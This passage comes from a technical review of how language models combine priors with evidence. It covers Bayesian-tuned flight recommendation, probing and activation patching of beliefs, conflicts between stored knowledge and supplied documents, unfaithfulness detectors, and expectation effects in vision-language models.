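Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) adapted the task and tuned the models in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a simulated user picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The user has a fixed preference of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A preference of −1 for price means a strong wish for cheap flights. The user values a flight by multiplying each feature by its preference and adding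 up the results. An assistant recommends a flight in each round and then learns which one the user chose, but never sees the preferences.

There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything, and this is few enough for exact inference. The Bayesian assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely. After each choice, it discards every user who would have chosen differently. It then averages the preferences of those who remain and recommends the flight that is best under that average. Its recommendations match the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

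### One update by hand

Suppose that only price and duration matter, each preference is −1, 0 or 1, and the user chooses between two flights. That leaves eight possible users. Flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8, and flight B has a price of 0.9 and a duration of 0.3. The user picks A, the cheap, slow one.

Someone who wants both low prices and short flights values A at −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0 and B at −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2, and so would also pick A. Repeating this for the others leaves four of the eight:

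| Preference for price, duration | At the start | After the first choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| −1, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0, +1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

When the user picks A, the probability that they want low prices rises from 3/8 to 3/4. In log-odds, the prior is −0.5. All three users who want low prices would pick A, but only one of the other five would, so the choice is five times as probable if the user wants low prices as it is if they don't. This factor of five adds 1.6 to the prior, which gives a posterior of +1.1.

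In the next round, flight C has a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.1, and flight D has a price of 0.3 and a duration of 0.8. The average preferences are now −0.75 for price and +0.25 for duration, which favour D. But the user picks C, and only someone who wants both low prices and short flights would choose it. The assistant's recommendation of D is wrong but reasonable, since D is the better flight for three of the four remaining users.

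### Three versions of one model

Qiu and colleagues trained one version of each language model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another on the users' true choices. For Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the later study, accuracy at predicting the user's choice was:

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 37% | 37% |
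| Tuned on true choices ("choice-tuned") | 50% | 61% |
| Tuned on the assistant's recommendations ("Bayes-tuned") | 57% | 76% |

Imitating a fallible assistant works better than learning the right answers, perhaps because the assistant's recommendations follow from the evidence so far, whereas early in a conversation the true choice often depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed. Qiu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that mistakes of any kind would help. When they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong ones, the tuned model reached only 45%.

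*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untuned models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. With real people as users, the untuned models recommended well from the start and then did not improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a model with a fixed prior can seem to be responding to the individual user. Testing with simulated users exposes the fixed prior, because as many of them prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

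### Acting Bayesian

For the first requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how often each version of Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant, whether or not the assistant was right. The Bayes-tuned model agreed in 84% of conversations and the choice-tuned model in 69%, while the untuned model was near chance. The order of the rounds should not matter when the user's preferences are fixed, and shuffling the first four made no significant difference.

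The models' mistakes are more informative. When they disagreed with the assistant, the Bayes-tuned model gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, while the choice-tuned model gave 48% and 26%. The Bayes-tuned model's uncertainty also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the choice-tuned model. But Qiu and colleagues had trained the Bayes-tuned model to give the assistant's answers, so close agreement is weak evidence of how it arrives at them.

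### Reading the beliefs

For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the assistant's probabilities for the five possible preferences on each feature. They took activations from the fifth round, so the "prior" is the belief after four choices and the "posterior" is the belief after five. They scored the probes by their divergence from the assistant's belief, where lower is better:

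| Quantity | Bayes-tuned | Choice-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (divergence) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior (divergence) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Update (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

For the prior, a probe that always gave the five preferences equal probability would have a divergence of 0.77 for stops and about 0.62 for each of the other features. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 of 42 in the tuned models, but none of these signals could be decoded from the untuned model.

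The untuned model had still learned something about the user. Qiu and colleagues asked untuned Gemma to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then applied the assistant's decision rule to the ratings. These recommendations were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% when Gemma recommended a flight directly. A fixed guess about travellers' tastes would do no better than chance on these simulated users, so the ratings must have reflected some of the evidence.

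Tsvilodub and colleagues use the update probe to approximate the likelihood, but they fitted it to the difference between the assistant's beliefs after the third and fourth choices. Stronger evidence can produce a smaller difference. In the hand-worked example, the first choice was five times as probable if the user wanted low prices than if they did not, and it raised the probability of that preference by 0.375. The second choice was impossible for a user without that preference, so it was infinitely strong evidence, but it raised the probability by only 0.25. Even a perfect probe for the difference would therefore give the second choice a lower value.

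The probe for the posterior uses activations from before the model learns the user's fifth choice, which the posterior depends on. At that point the best forecast of the posterior is the prior, because the possible posteriors average out to it. The probe could therefore do fairly well by recovering only the prior.

So the three decoded quantities do not come from a single application of Bayes' rule, and subtracting the decoded prior from the decoded posterior would not measure the effect of the fifth choice. The probes provide good evidence that the tuned models encode a belief about the user after four choices, and weaker evidence that they encode how that belief has just changed.

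The strength of the belief is also uncertain. When some of the user's choices were random, the decoded beliefs were much too confident, with divergences of 0.52 and 0.58 in the Bayes-tuned model. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the probes were overconfident because they were fitted only to consistent users. Heavily flattening the decoded probabilities brought the divergences below 0.1, but it also pushes any belief towards equal probabilities, so the good fit afterwards is weak evidence that the model represented its uncertainty correctly.

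### When a decodable belief is also used

As with the mouse recordings, a decoded belief may not affect the choice. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties even from models that could not use them for their task. Meeting the third requirement therefore takes an intervention.

For each belief, such as that the user wants short flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the 500 training conversations in which the assistant held that belief most strongly. They mixed this average equally with the model's own activations across eight layers, at the token reporting the fourth choice and the next 32 tokens. They then gave the assistant the same belief and recalculated its recommendation, which changed in 31% to 38% of conversations.

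A model that uses the belief should switch to the assistant's new recommendation in those conversations and keep its answer in the rest. Balanced accuracy averages the model's success rates in the two groups, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0.5. The Bayes-tuned model scored 0.77 and the choice-tuned model 0.52. Blending in a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

This is decent evidence that the Bayes-tuned model uses something close to the belief. But the averaged activations may also contain information about the flights those 500 users had chosen, in which case the patch partly changes the model's evidence. The comparison with the choice-tuned model is weaker, because the researchers chose the layers and positions to suit the Bayes-tuned model, and the choice-tuned model may use its belief elsewhere.

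The edit also had to be large. Changing one position in one layer had no effect, and adding a steering vector reached at most 0.59. This suggests the belief is spread over many positions, as a count of coin tosses might be.

In the upper layers, the probes could still decode the belief, but patching it no longer changed the recommendation. This is unsurprising in a transformer, because activations at an earlier position can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer reads them, and after the last layer, no attention remains to do so. Probes near the top of the network can therefore accurately decode a belief that the model has already finished using.

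*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the same pattern in a vision transformer that counts shapes. In its final layers, probes at the positions of the shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions didn't change the model's count. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but patching could change the count. The layer where a probe works best can therefore be the wrong one for measuring what the answer depends on.

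Even in the flight task, the probe's error on the prior in a conversation did not predict the quality of the model's answer, measured by how far the model's probabilities for the three flights were from the assistant's.

### Updating step by step or all at once

An exact observer gets the same result whether it updates after every choice or combines all the evidence at the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the Bayes-tuned model's attention to see which method it follows more closely. Agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when each recommendation could draw only on the previous round's feedback, so that older evidence had to arrive through a belief carried forward. It fell only to 0.68 when the last recommendation could read all the earlier flights and choices, but the rounds in between could not pass the evidence along. Blocking the same number of tokens at random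 lowered agreement to between 0.28 and 0.38.

The result favours updating all at once, which is also how attention works in the small transformers whose exact posteriors are known. But both masks did considerable damage, so the model probably uses both routes. The model had also never trained with blocked attention, and the gentler mask leaves all the evidence visible at the end, which would help under many mechanisms. The gap between the masks was smaller in Llama and Qwen.

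### From a belief to a choice

A model could encode a good belief and still recommend the wrong flight. To test the fourth requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the Bayesian assistant's rule for choosing a flight to the belief that the probes decoded from each model. If the resulting choices agree with the assistant's much more often than the model's own answers do, the model is failing to use information it encodes.

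| Model family | Bayes-tuned, decoded belief | Gain over own answers | Choice-tuned, decoded belief | Gain over own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | +0.02 | 0.78 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | +0.03 | 0.82 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | +0.07 | 0.74 | +0.06 |

In Gemma and Llama, the Bayes-tuned model gains little, so most of its remaining error seems to come from the belief itself. The paper's title calls such models "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". The choice-tuned models gain more and apparently don't use everything they encode.

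Similar accuracy does not show that the model performs the same calculation as the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that they tested this step without intervening on it. They did exchange beliefs between the two tuned versions of Gemma. Patching the Bayes-tuned model's beliefs into the choice-tuned model raised the latter's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77, which suggests that better beliefs explain only part of the difference.

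Qwen does not fit this account. Its two versions gained about equally from the assistant's rule, and patching its beliefs left balanced accuracy near chance. Qiu and colleagues had found something similar when they asked Qwen to rate the user's preferences. After Bayesian tuning, its direct recommendations were right 68% of the time, but recommendations based on those ratings were right only 36%. A model can evidently show Bayes-like behaviour and have a readable belief without any sign that the belief produces the behaviour.

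### Without a Bayesian target

The probes need an exact belief to fit, and most tasks do not have one. Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on web shopping, where the range of possible preferences is too large and vague for a Bayesian assistant. Bayesian tuning on the flight task raised Gemma's final accuracy on web shopping from 54% to 73%, so the skill carried over to a task without an exact belief to fit. It is unknown whether the decoded beliefs carry over too.

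One alternative is to train a probe to predict what users want from the model's activations. This requires only users with known preferences. Under the standard training loss, the probe's optimal output is the posterior given the activations. But the probe estimates what an observer could infer from the activations, which may be more than the model itself infers.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) instead fitted a model of behaviour that allows for mistakes. Players sample four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then say which one is biased. The fit estimates, among other things, whether a player forgets old evidence or clings to it. It indicated that gpt-oss-20b remembered evidence nearly perfectly when it reasoned at length, but clung to old evidence when it reasoned briefly. In an example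 game where the evidence shifted from one button to another, the network's activations followed the shift only with long reasoning. When a network is not ideal, as with the mice that averaged their recent choices, a target based on its own behaviour is more appropriate than an ideal one. However, Guiomar and colleagues built their fit from the exact posterior, and they did not test whether the activations caused the choices.

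Researchers can also search for beliefs without any target. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in an ordinary Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes, like those that represent beliefs in small transformers. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Only one of those five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model, and it seemed to represent whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Random groups of features often scored as well on steering as the other candidates, so this is preliminary evidence at best.

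Another approach is to have the model write down its beliefs. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training a language model to write out an approximate Bayesian teacher's beliefs, such as how much a user cares about each feature of a film, before acting. This needs no probe, but someone still has to build the teacher. As with decoded beliefs, one also has to test whether changing the written beliefs changes the answer.

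Patching does not require an exact posterior. A researcher could average activations over shoppers known to want low prices, patch the average into another conversation, and check whether the model recommends cheaper products. This would show whether the model uses the belief that a shopper wants low prices, but not whether it weighs that belief correctly against the new evidence.

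## Stored facts against a supplied document

Factual questions have no exact posterior to fit a probe to, but they have the advantage that the prior and the evidence can favour visibly different answers. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. A model that answers "London" has followed the prompt, and one that answers "Paris" has followed its parametric knowledge.

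Such conflicts also occur in ordinary use. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The documents may be newer than the model's training data, or wrong.

### How far a document moves the answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues proposed two early measures in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). A document's persuasion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answer probabilities when given that document from its average answer probabilities over many documents. A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of those documents, so it measures how easily documents in general change the answer.

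Suppose that one document in ten gives London as the capital of France and the other nine give Paris. A model assigns London a probability of 0.8 after a London document and 0.02 after a Paris document. Its average probability for London is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, and the persuasion score of a London document is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.098) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.902) = 1.38 nats

A Paris document scores only 0.05, and the susceptibility of the question is 0.1 × 1.38 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.18 nats.

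In log-odds, a London document moves the model 3.6 towards London and a Paris document moves it 1.7 towards Paris. The first shift is about twice the second, but the persuasion scores differ by a factor of 28. Like complexity in the pirate example, persuasion is small when the evidence confirms what the model already expected. Persuasion also ignores the direction of the shift, so a document could score highly even if it pushed the model away from what the document claims. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) fixed this second problem with a score for how far a document moves the answer towards a chosen target.

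Du and colleagues tested their scores on Pythia models, with questions about 122 kinds of fact. In the model they examined most closely, answers about familiar entities were less susceptible to the supplied documents, as one would expect if familiarity strengthens the prior. But the persuasion score only moderately predicted whether the model would adopt a document's answer. Documents whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than the rest for 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-or-no questions.

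### One direction that switches the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of a model that determines whether its answer comes from stored facts or from the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that contained a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They then patched activations between pairs of runs that differed only in the instruction. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, although the answers became readable only in later layers. This suggests that the middle layers encode which source to use and later layers retrieve the matching answer.

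At layer 16, the researchers searched for a single direction that encodes the choice. They trained a unit vector u so that copying the activation along u from the run with the opposite instruction would flip the answer. Then they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the activation along u by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

With c = 6 the model should give the document's answer, and with c = −6 the stored answer. The fine-tuned model got both answers right for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it was given written instructions.

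The same direction also worked in models without this fine-tuning. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama reached 73%. The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, scored 0% on bare questions, but it did better with ten worked examples in the prompt than with written instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The fine-tuning therefore probably did not create the direction. But c only switches between the sources and doesn't measure how much each one contributed. And because the researchers trained u to flip answers, its success doesn't prove that an unedited model chooses its source this way.

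Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested a related direction using only values that occur naturally. They kept a false claim fixed and varied its authority, from "The grass is definitely purple" to an unverified rumour that it is. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. They estimated a direction for authority from prompts in which the claim was true, then swapped the values along it between confident and doubtful versions of the same false claim, at eight layers. The effects of swapping both ways added up to 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, where a complete exchange would total 200%. A single swap in Qwen therefore moved its choices only about a third of the way. Swaps along random directions closed almost none of the gap.

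The directions also transferred poorly between topics. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from the colour questions closed 9%. When a direction was transferred between facts about states and facts about countries, it separated confident from doubtful wording almost perfectly, but swapping values along it in any one layer barely changed the answer. These results concern authority, not the direction Minder and colleagues found, but they make a universal switch less likely.

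### Attention heads that change sides

Other researchers had divided attention heads into "context heads", which promote the document's answer, and "memory heads", which promote the model's stored answer. Comparing the output of the two groups could give an estimate of the prior's share if the division were stable, but Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that it is not. They removed heads from Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capital cities. The document made a false claim, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph that supported it.

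When the claim was a single sentence, removing one head raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13, as if the head had been promoting memory. With the paragraph, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. The effects of removing heads were also not additive. With the paragraph, removing the best head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. A head's effect depends on the activations it receives, so a label based on one kind of conflict may be wrong for another.

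### Scores from a single run

Some detectors try to catch unfaithful answers by estimating how much a model relies on the supplied document and on stored knowledge as it writes. An unfaithful answer contains claims that the document contradicts or does not support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, combined two scores. For the document, they took the 10% of its tokens that an attention head attended to most and measured how similar their final activations were to those of the token the model was writing. For stored knowledge, they measured how much each feed-forward network changed the prediction, because earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in these networks. They converted the residual stream into token probabilities just before and just after the network, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions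 differ. In Llama-2-7B, unfaithful answers tended to have lower document scores and, in the later layers, higher stored-knowledge scores. Sun and colleagues call both scores "intuitive proxies" that may not be exact.

DarkLens, which Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, introduced, keeps the stored-knowledge score and replaces the document score with something simpler. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect the logits, and the weakest 5% of all directions make up the "dark space". In Qwen3-8B, that is 205 directions out of 4,096. The dark matter ratio is the length of an activation's dark part divided by the length of the whole activation:

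DMR = ‖dark part of h‖ / ‖h‖

An activation with a dark part of length 3 and a visible part of length 4 has a total length of 5, so its ratio is 0.6. A high ratio is supposed to indicate that the model is using the document. For each token, DarkLens calculates

score = sum of stored-knowledge scores − β × DMR

and averages the results over the answer. A high score is a warning that the answer may be unfaithful. The researchers choose β, the layers and the size of the dark space to make detection as accurate as possible on a validation set.

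Part of the evidence linking a model's use of documents to directions with almost no effect on the output comes from copying. Kuleshova and colleagues gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, a repeat that a model can predict only by looking back. When they swapped the parts of activations that lie along these "dark" directions between different sequences, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the repeated half fell almost to zero for many groups of layers. A control that did equal damage to the prediction of ordinary text left copying largely intact.

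The researchers then used passages with a false answer inserted. One describes the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, but with the name "Gyanendra of Nepal" in place of Paul Hogan. They shuffled the dark parts of the activations among prompt positions in layers 20 to 23 and counted how often the model gave the target answer a higher probability than the alternative. The target was the document's answer in the two sets with passages, and the true answer in three sets of yes-or-no questions without a passage.

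| Test | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Dark parts shuffled | Control | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Dark parts shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

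In Qwen, the shuffle severely impaired the use of documents but barely affected factual recall. The effect in Llama was much milder. The two kinds of test differ in more than the source of the answer, because the factual questions were short and needed only "yes" or "no". The factual questions show that recall survives the shuffle when there is no competing document.

Kuleshova and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On long answers to search questions, DarkLens scored 0.71 to 0.77 across three models and ReDeEP scored 0.63 to 0.72. A baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities scored 0.67 to 0.75, so much of this performance was possible without looking inside the model. On one-sentence news summaries, DarkLens scored 0.02 to 0.09 higher than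 ReDeEP in all six models. On a second set of summaries, the two had similar scores, and neither exceeded 0.66.

### Whether the scores split prior from evidence

DarkLens subtracts a document score from a stored-knowledge score. If this were a comparison of evidence with prior, both scores should matter, but on the search questions the dark matter ratio alone did as well as the full detector. Adding the stored-knowledge score helped in a few cases. On Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, for example, it raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65, but the stored-knowledge score alone also reached 0.65.

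Neither score is in log-odds, and neither shows which answer a source supports. If a feed-forward network moves the probabilities of two answers from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the stored-knowledge score is 0.10 nats. The score is the same if the network moves them to 0.1 and 0.9, although the first change adds 2.2 to the log-odds of the first answer and the second subtracts 2.2. The feed-forward network may also be processing information that attention has brought in from the document, in which case the change isn't stored knowledge in any useful sense. The dark matter ratio is a proportion of a vector's length, so two documents that support opposite answers can produce the same value. Because the researchers choose β for detection, a total of zero does not mean that the sources contributed equally.

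Another result seems to count against a Bayesian reading. On the passages with inserted answers, the researchers also tracked a plausible distractor, a name that appeared in neither the passage nor the model's stored answer. When they disrupted the dark space, the stored answer and the distractor became more probable by almost the same factor. Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that the model then favors generally plausible answers instead of retrieving the one it has stored.

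An ideal observer could show the same pattern, though. Suppose it gives the document's answer a probability of 0.90, the stored answer 0.09 and the distractor 0.01. If the evidence for the document's answer becomes ten times weaker, the ratio becomes 9 to 9 to 1, and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The stored answer and the distractor are both 5.3 times as probable as before, because weakening the evidence for one answer leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The result does show that a model can use the document less without memory having a stronger influence. Testing whether the model had returned to its prior would require comparing the odds of the stored answer against the distractor with the same odds when the model never saw the document.

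A split in log-odds would start from that second measurement, as *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) does for images combined with text. The same method would work for text alone, but it would have the same problems with missing inputs as every such baseline.

### What makes a stored fact resist

On a Bayesian account, a model should rely more on a stored fact if its training data contained that fact often and consistently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, each with a single false sentence as the document. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer. In the middle column, the models had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In the last column, which covers 100 of the questions, the models were told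 to rely on their own knowledge.

| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

The frequency of a fact mattered mainly when the model had already answered. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 71% of the most popular ones, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. An ideal observer would not treat its own earlier answer as new information, so the difference between the first two columns is hard to explain as a weighing of evidence. (The later turn also began with the words "New source disagrees", which may account for part of it.)

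Consistency, by contrast, predicted nothing once popularity was known. Jeripity Venkata estimated it from the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts. This measure is crude because it counts edits to the whole entry rather than to the fact in question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes an earlier study that included disputed facts and facts that change over time. In that study, a fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Unfortunately, models resisted documents most on changeable facts, which are the ones a document is most likely to correct, and least on facts that never change.

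Even the effect of frequency isn't universal. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capital cities and found that how often a country is mentioned had a clear effect in only 17 of them. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which trained on far more text than the older models and so may have stored even rare facts firmly. Larger models generally relied more on memory. But some small models that seemed to trust the document had no stored answer to compare with it, since they couldn't name a single book's author without help.

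The largest effects came from the wording of the task. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", and this change alone moved Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Supporting the false claim with a coherent passage instead of a single sentence increased use of the document in all 31 models.

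Some of this is reasonable. "Based only on this document, what is the capital of France?" is a question about the document, so "London" is the correct answer whatever one believes about France. The instruction changes the question, not the prior or the evidence. A large effect from "Of course" is harder to defend. As with beliefs about coins, a measurement of how much a model relies on memory applies only to the kind of prompt used to obtain it.

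Stored knowledge can also matter when no stored answer competes with the document's. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took introductions to Wikipedia articles and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones, keeping the logic of each text intact. On questions whose answers changed, the replacements lowered the reasoning accuracy of all nine models tested, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. When the models failed, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Familiar content apparently makes a document easier to reason about, and a measure that only compares a document's answer with a stored one would not detect this effect.

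### When to follow the document

In May 2024, Google's search engine returned an answer that recommended adding glue to pizza. It had retrieved a joke from a forum and repeated it as advice. DarkLens would not flag such an answer, because it checks whether the answer agrees with the document, not whether it is true.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, treat the choice as a Bayesian decision in its own right. When the document and the model disagree, at most one of them is right, and

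log [P(document right | E) / P(model right | E)] = log [P(document right) / P(model right)] + log [P(E | document right) / P(E | model right)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which compares how often the document and the model are right in conflicts of this kind. The second is the evidence about this particular conflict. Suppose that in one application the document is right in 90% of conflicts and the model in 5%, which gives a prior of +2.9. The model gives the same answer every time it is asked, and this is four times as common when the model is right as when the document is right, so the evidence is −1.4. The total is +1.5, which favours the document. In another application, the document is right in 30% of conflicts and the model in 60%, so the prior is −0.7. With the same evidence, the total is −2.1, which favours the model.

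A fixed rule such as "follow the document" ignores the first term. Its average score changes linearly with the share of correct documents, so it can be best in some applications and poor in others. Adjusting the document's influence to the size of the disagreement doesn't help, because that size doesn't indicate whether the model or the document is right. One such method, AdaCAD, amplifies the document's influence in proportion to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the document was wrong, the average divergence was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer alone, a wrong document led to a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with ordinary prompting.

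Pham and Tran built a system that keeps both answers. The model first writes down what it knows, and a small classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The user supplies π, the expected share of correct documents, and the system adjusts the log-odds of any answer taken from the document by

log [π/(1 − π)] − log [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share in the classifier's training data, 0.25. If the classifier gives the document's answer a probability of 0.4 and the user expects three documents in four to be right, the adjustment is +2.2 and the probability becomes 0.86. The system answers only if the best candidate exceeds 0.5.

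The system was tested on questions with supplied documents, a quarter of them fully correct and the rest deliberately altered. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The advantage depended on the model having useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, which Qwen mostly got wrong by itself, the system scored 2.0 and ordinary prompting scored 11.4. The classifier also became overconfident on a new kind of document, giving its answers an average probability of 0.49 when only 18% were right.

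Conflicts are far more common in these tests than they usually are. Augenstein reports that clear contradictions are rare in documents retrieved for real claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject what they are given. The right value of π therefore has to be estimated from the application, for instance by checking a sample of its retrieved documents by hand, because a single prompt is not enough to determine it.

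## Expectation against the image in vision-language models

A photograph, like a document, can contradict a model's stored knowledge, and this case is the closest machine counterpart to human perception. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2026) reports that leading models failed to notice a fourth stripe added to the three-striped Adidas logo. They averaged 17% accuracy at counting such features in altered versions of familiar things. Low accuracy alone cannot show that expectation caused the errors, because a model that counts badly would also fail. To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure what the model expected and control how clear the picture is.

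### Clarity and expectation

Vankadaru and DuTell did both with eleven open models from eight architectures. They assembled 2,320 conflicts, each a picture paired with a statement or question whose answer in the picture differs from the commonly expected one. Their main results come from 500 synthetic pictures that defy common sense, like the pirate with the eagle. They first gave each model the text alone and kept a conflict only if the model gave the expected answer the higher probability. They measure the prior as π, the log-odds of the expected answer given the text alone. When the picture was added, the models gave the answer that matched it in 64% to 82% of the remaining conflicts.

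Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. The precision τ represents the picture's clarity and equals 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of radius σ, so a clean picture has τ = 1 and log τ = 0. π is measured relative to its median, so c is the log-odds that the model's answer follows the picture when the picture is clean and the prior is typical.

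In LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. Suppose a clean picture wins 75% of the time against a typical prior. A blur of radius 8 lowers τ to 1/65 and subtracts 0.31 × 4.17 = 1.3 from the log-odds, and a prior that is stronger by 3 subtracts 0.66. The image's chances of winning are then:

| | Typical prior | Prior stronger by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Blur of radius 8 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

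The weights on the prior and on clarity were both reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models, but in Gemma-3-12B the prior's weight could have been zero. The two effects added without a detectable interaction. Cue combination predicts this because Bayes' rule adds prior and evidence in log-odds. The criterion for "no interaction" was lenient, since a model could pass even if its weight on clarity changed by almost half for each standard deviation of the prior. For several models, though, the data ruled out a change of more than about a fifth.

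Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a large original. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures before shrinking, these models seemed insensitive to clarity, with values of a between −0.01 and 0.07. When they blurred the pictures after shrinking, the values rose to between 0.31 and 0.33.

The equation predicts individual conflicts poorly. On conflicts left out of the fitting, its two terms explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of error in predicted probabilities. One likely reason is that τ measures how much the experimenters degraded a picture, not how strongly the picture supports its answer. A large eagle in the foreground and a small one in shadow both have τ = 1. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against cue combination, but it means nobody can use the equation to tell whether a particular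 answer came from the prior.

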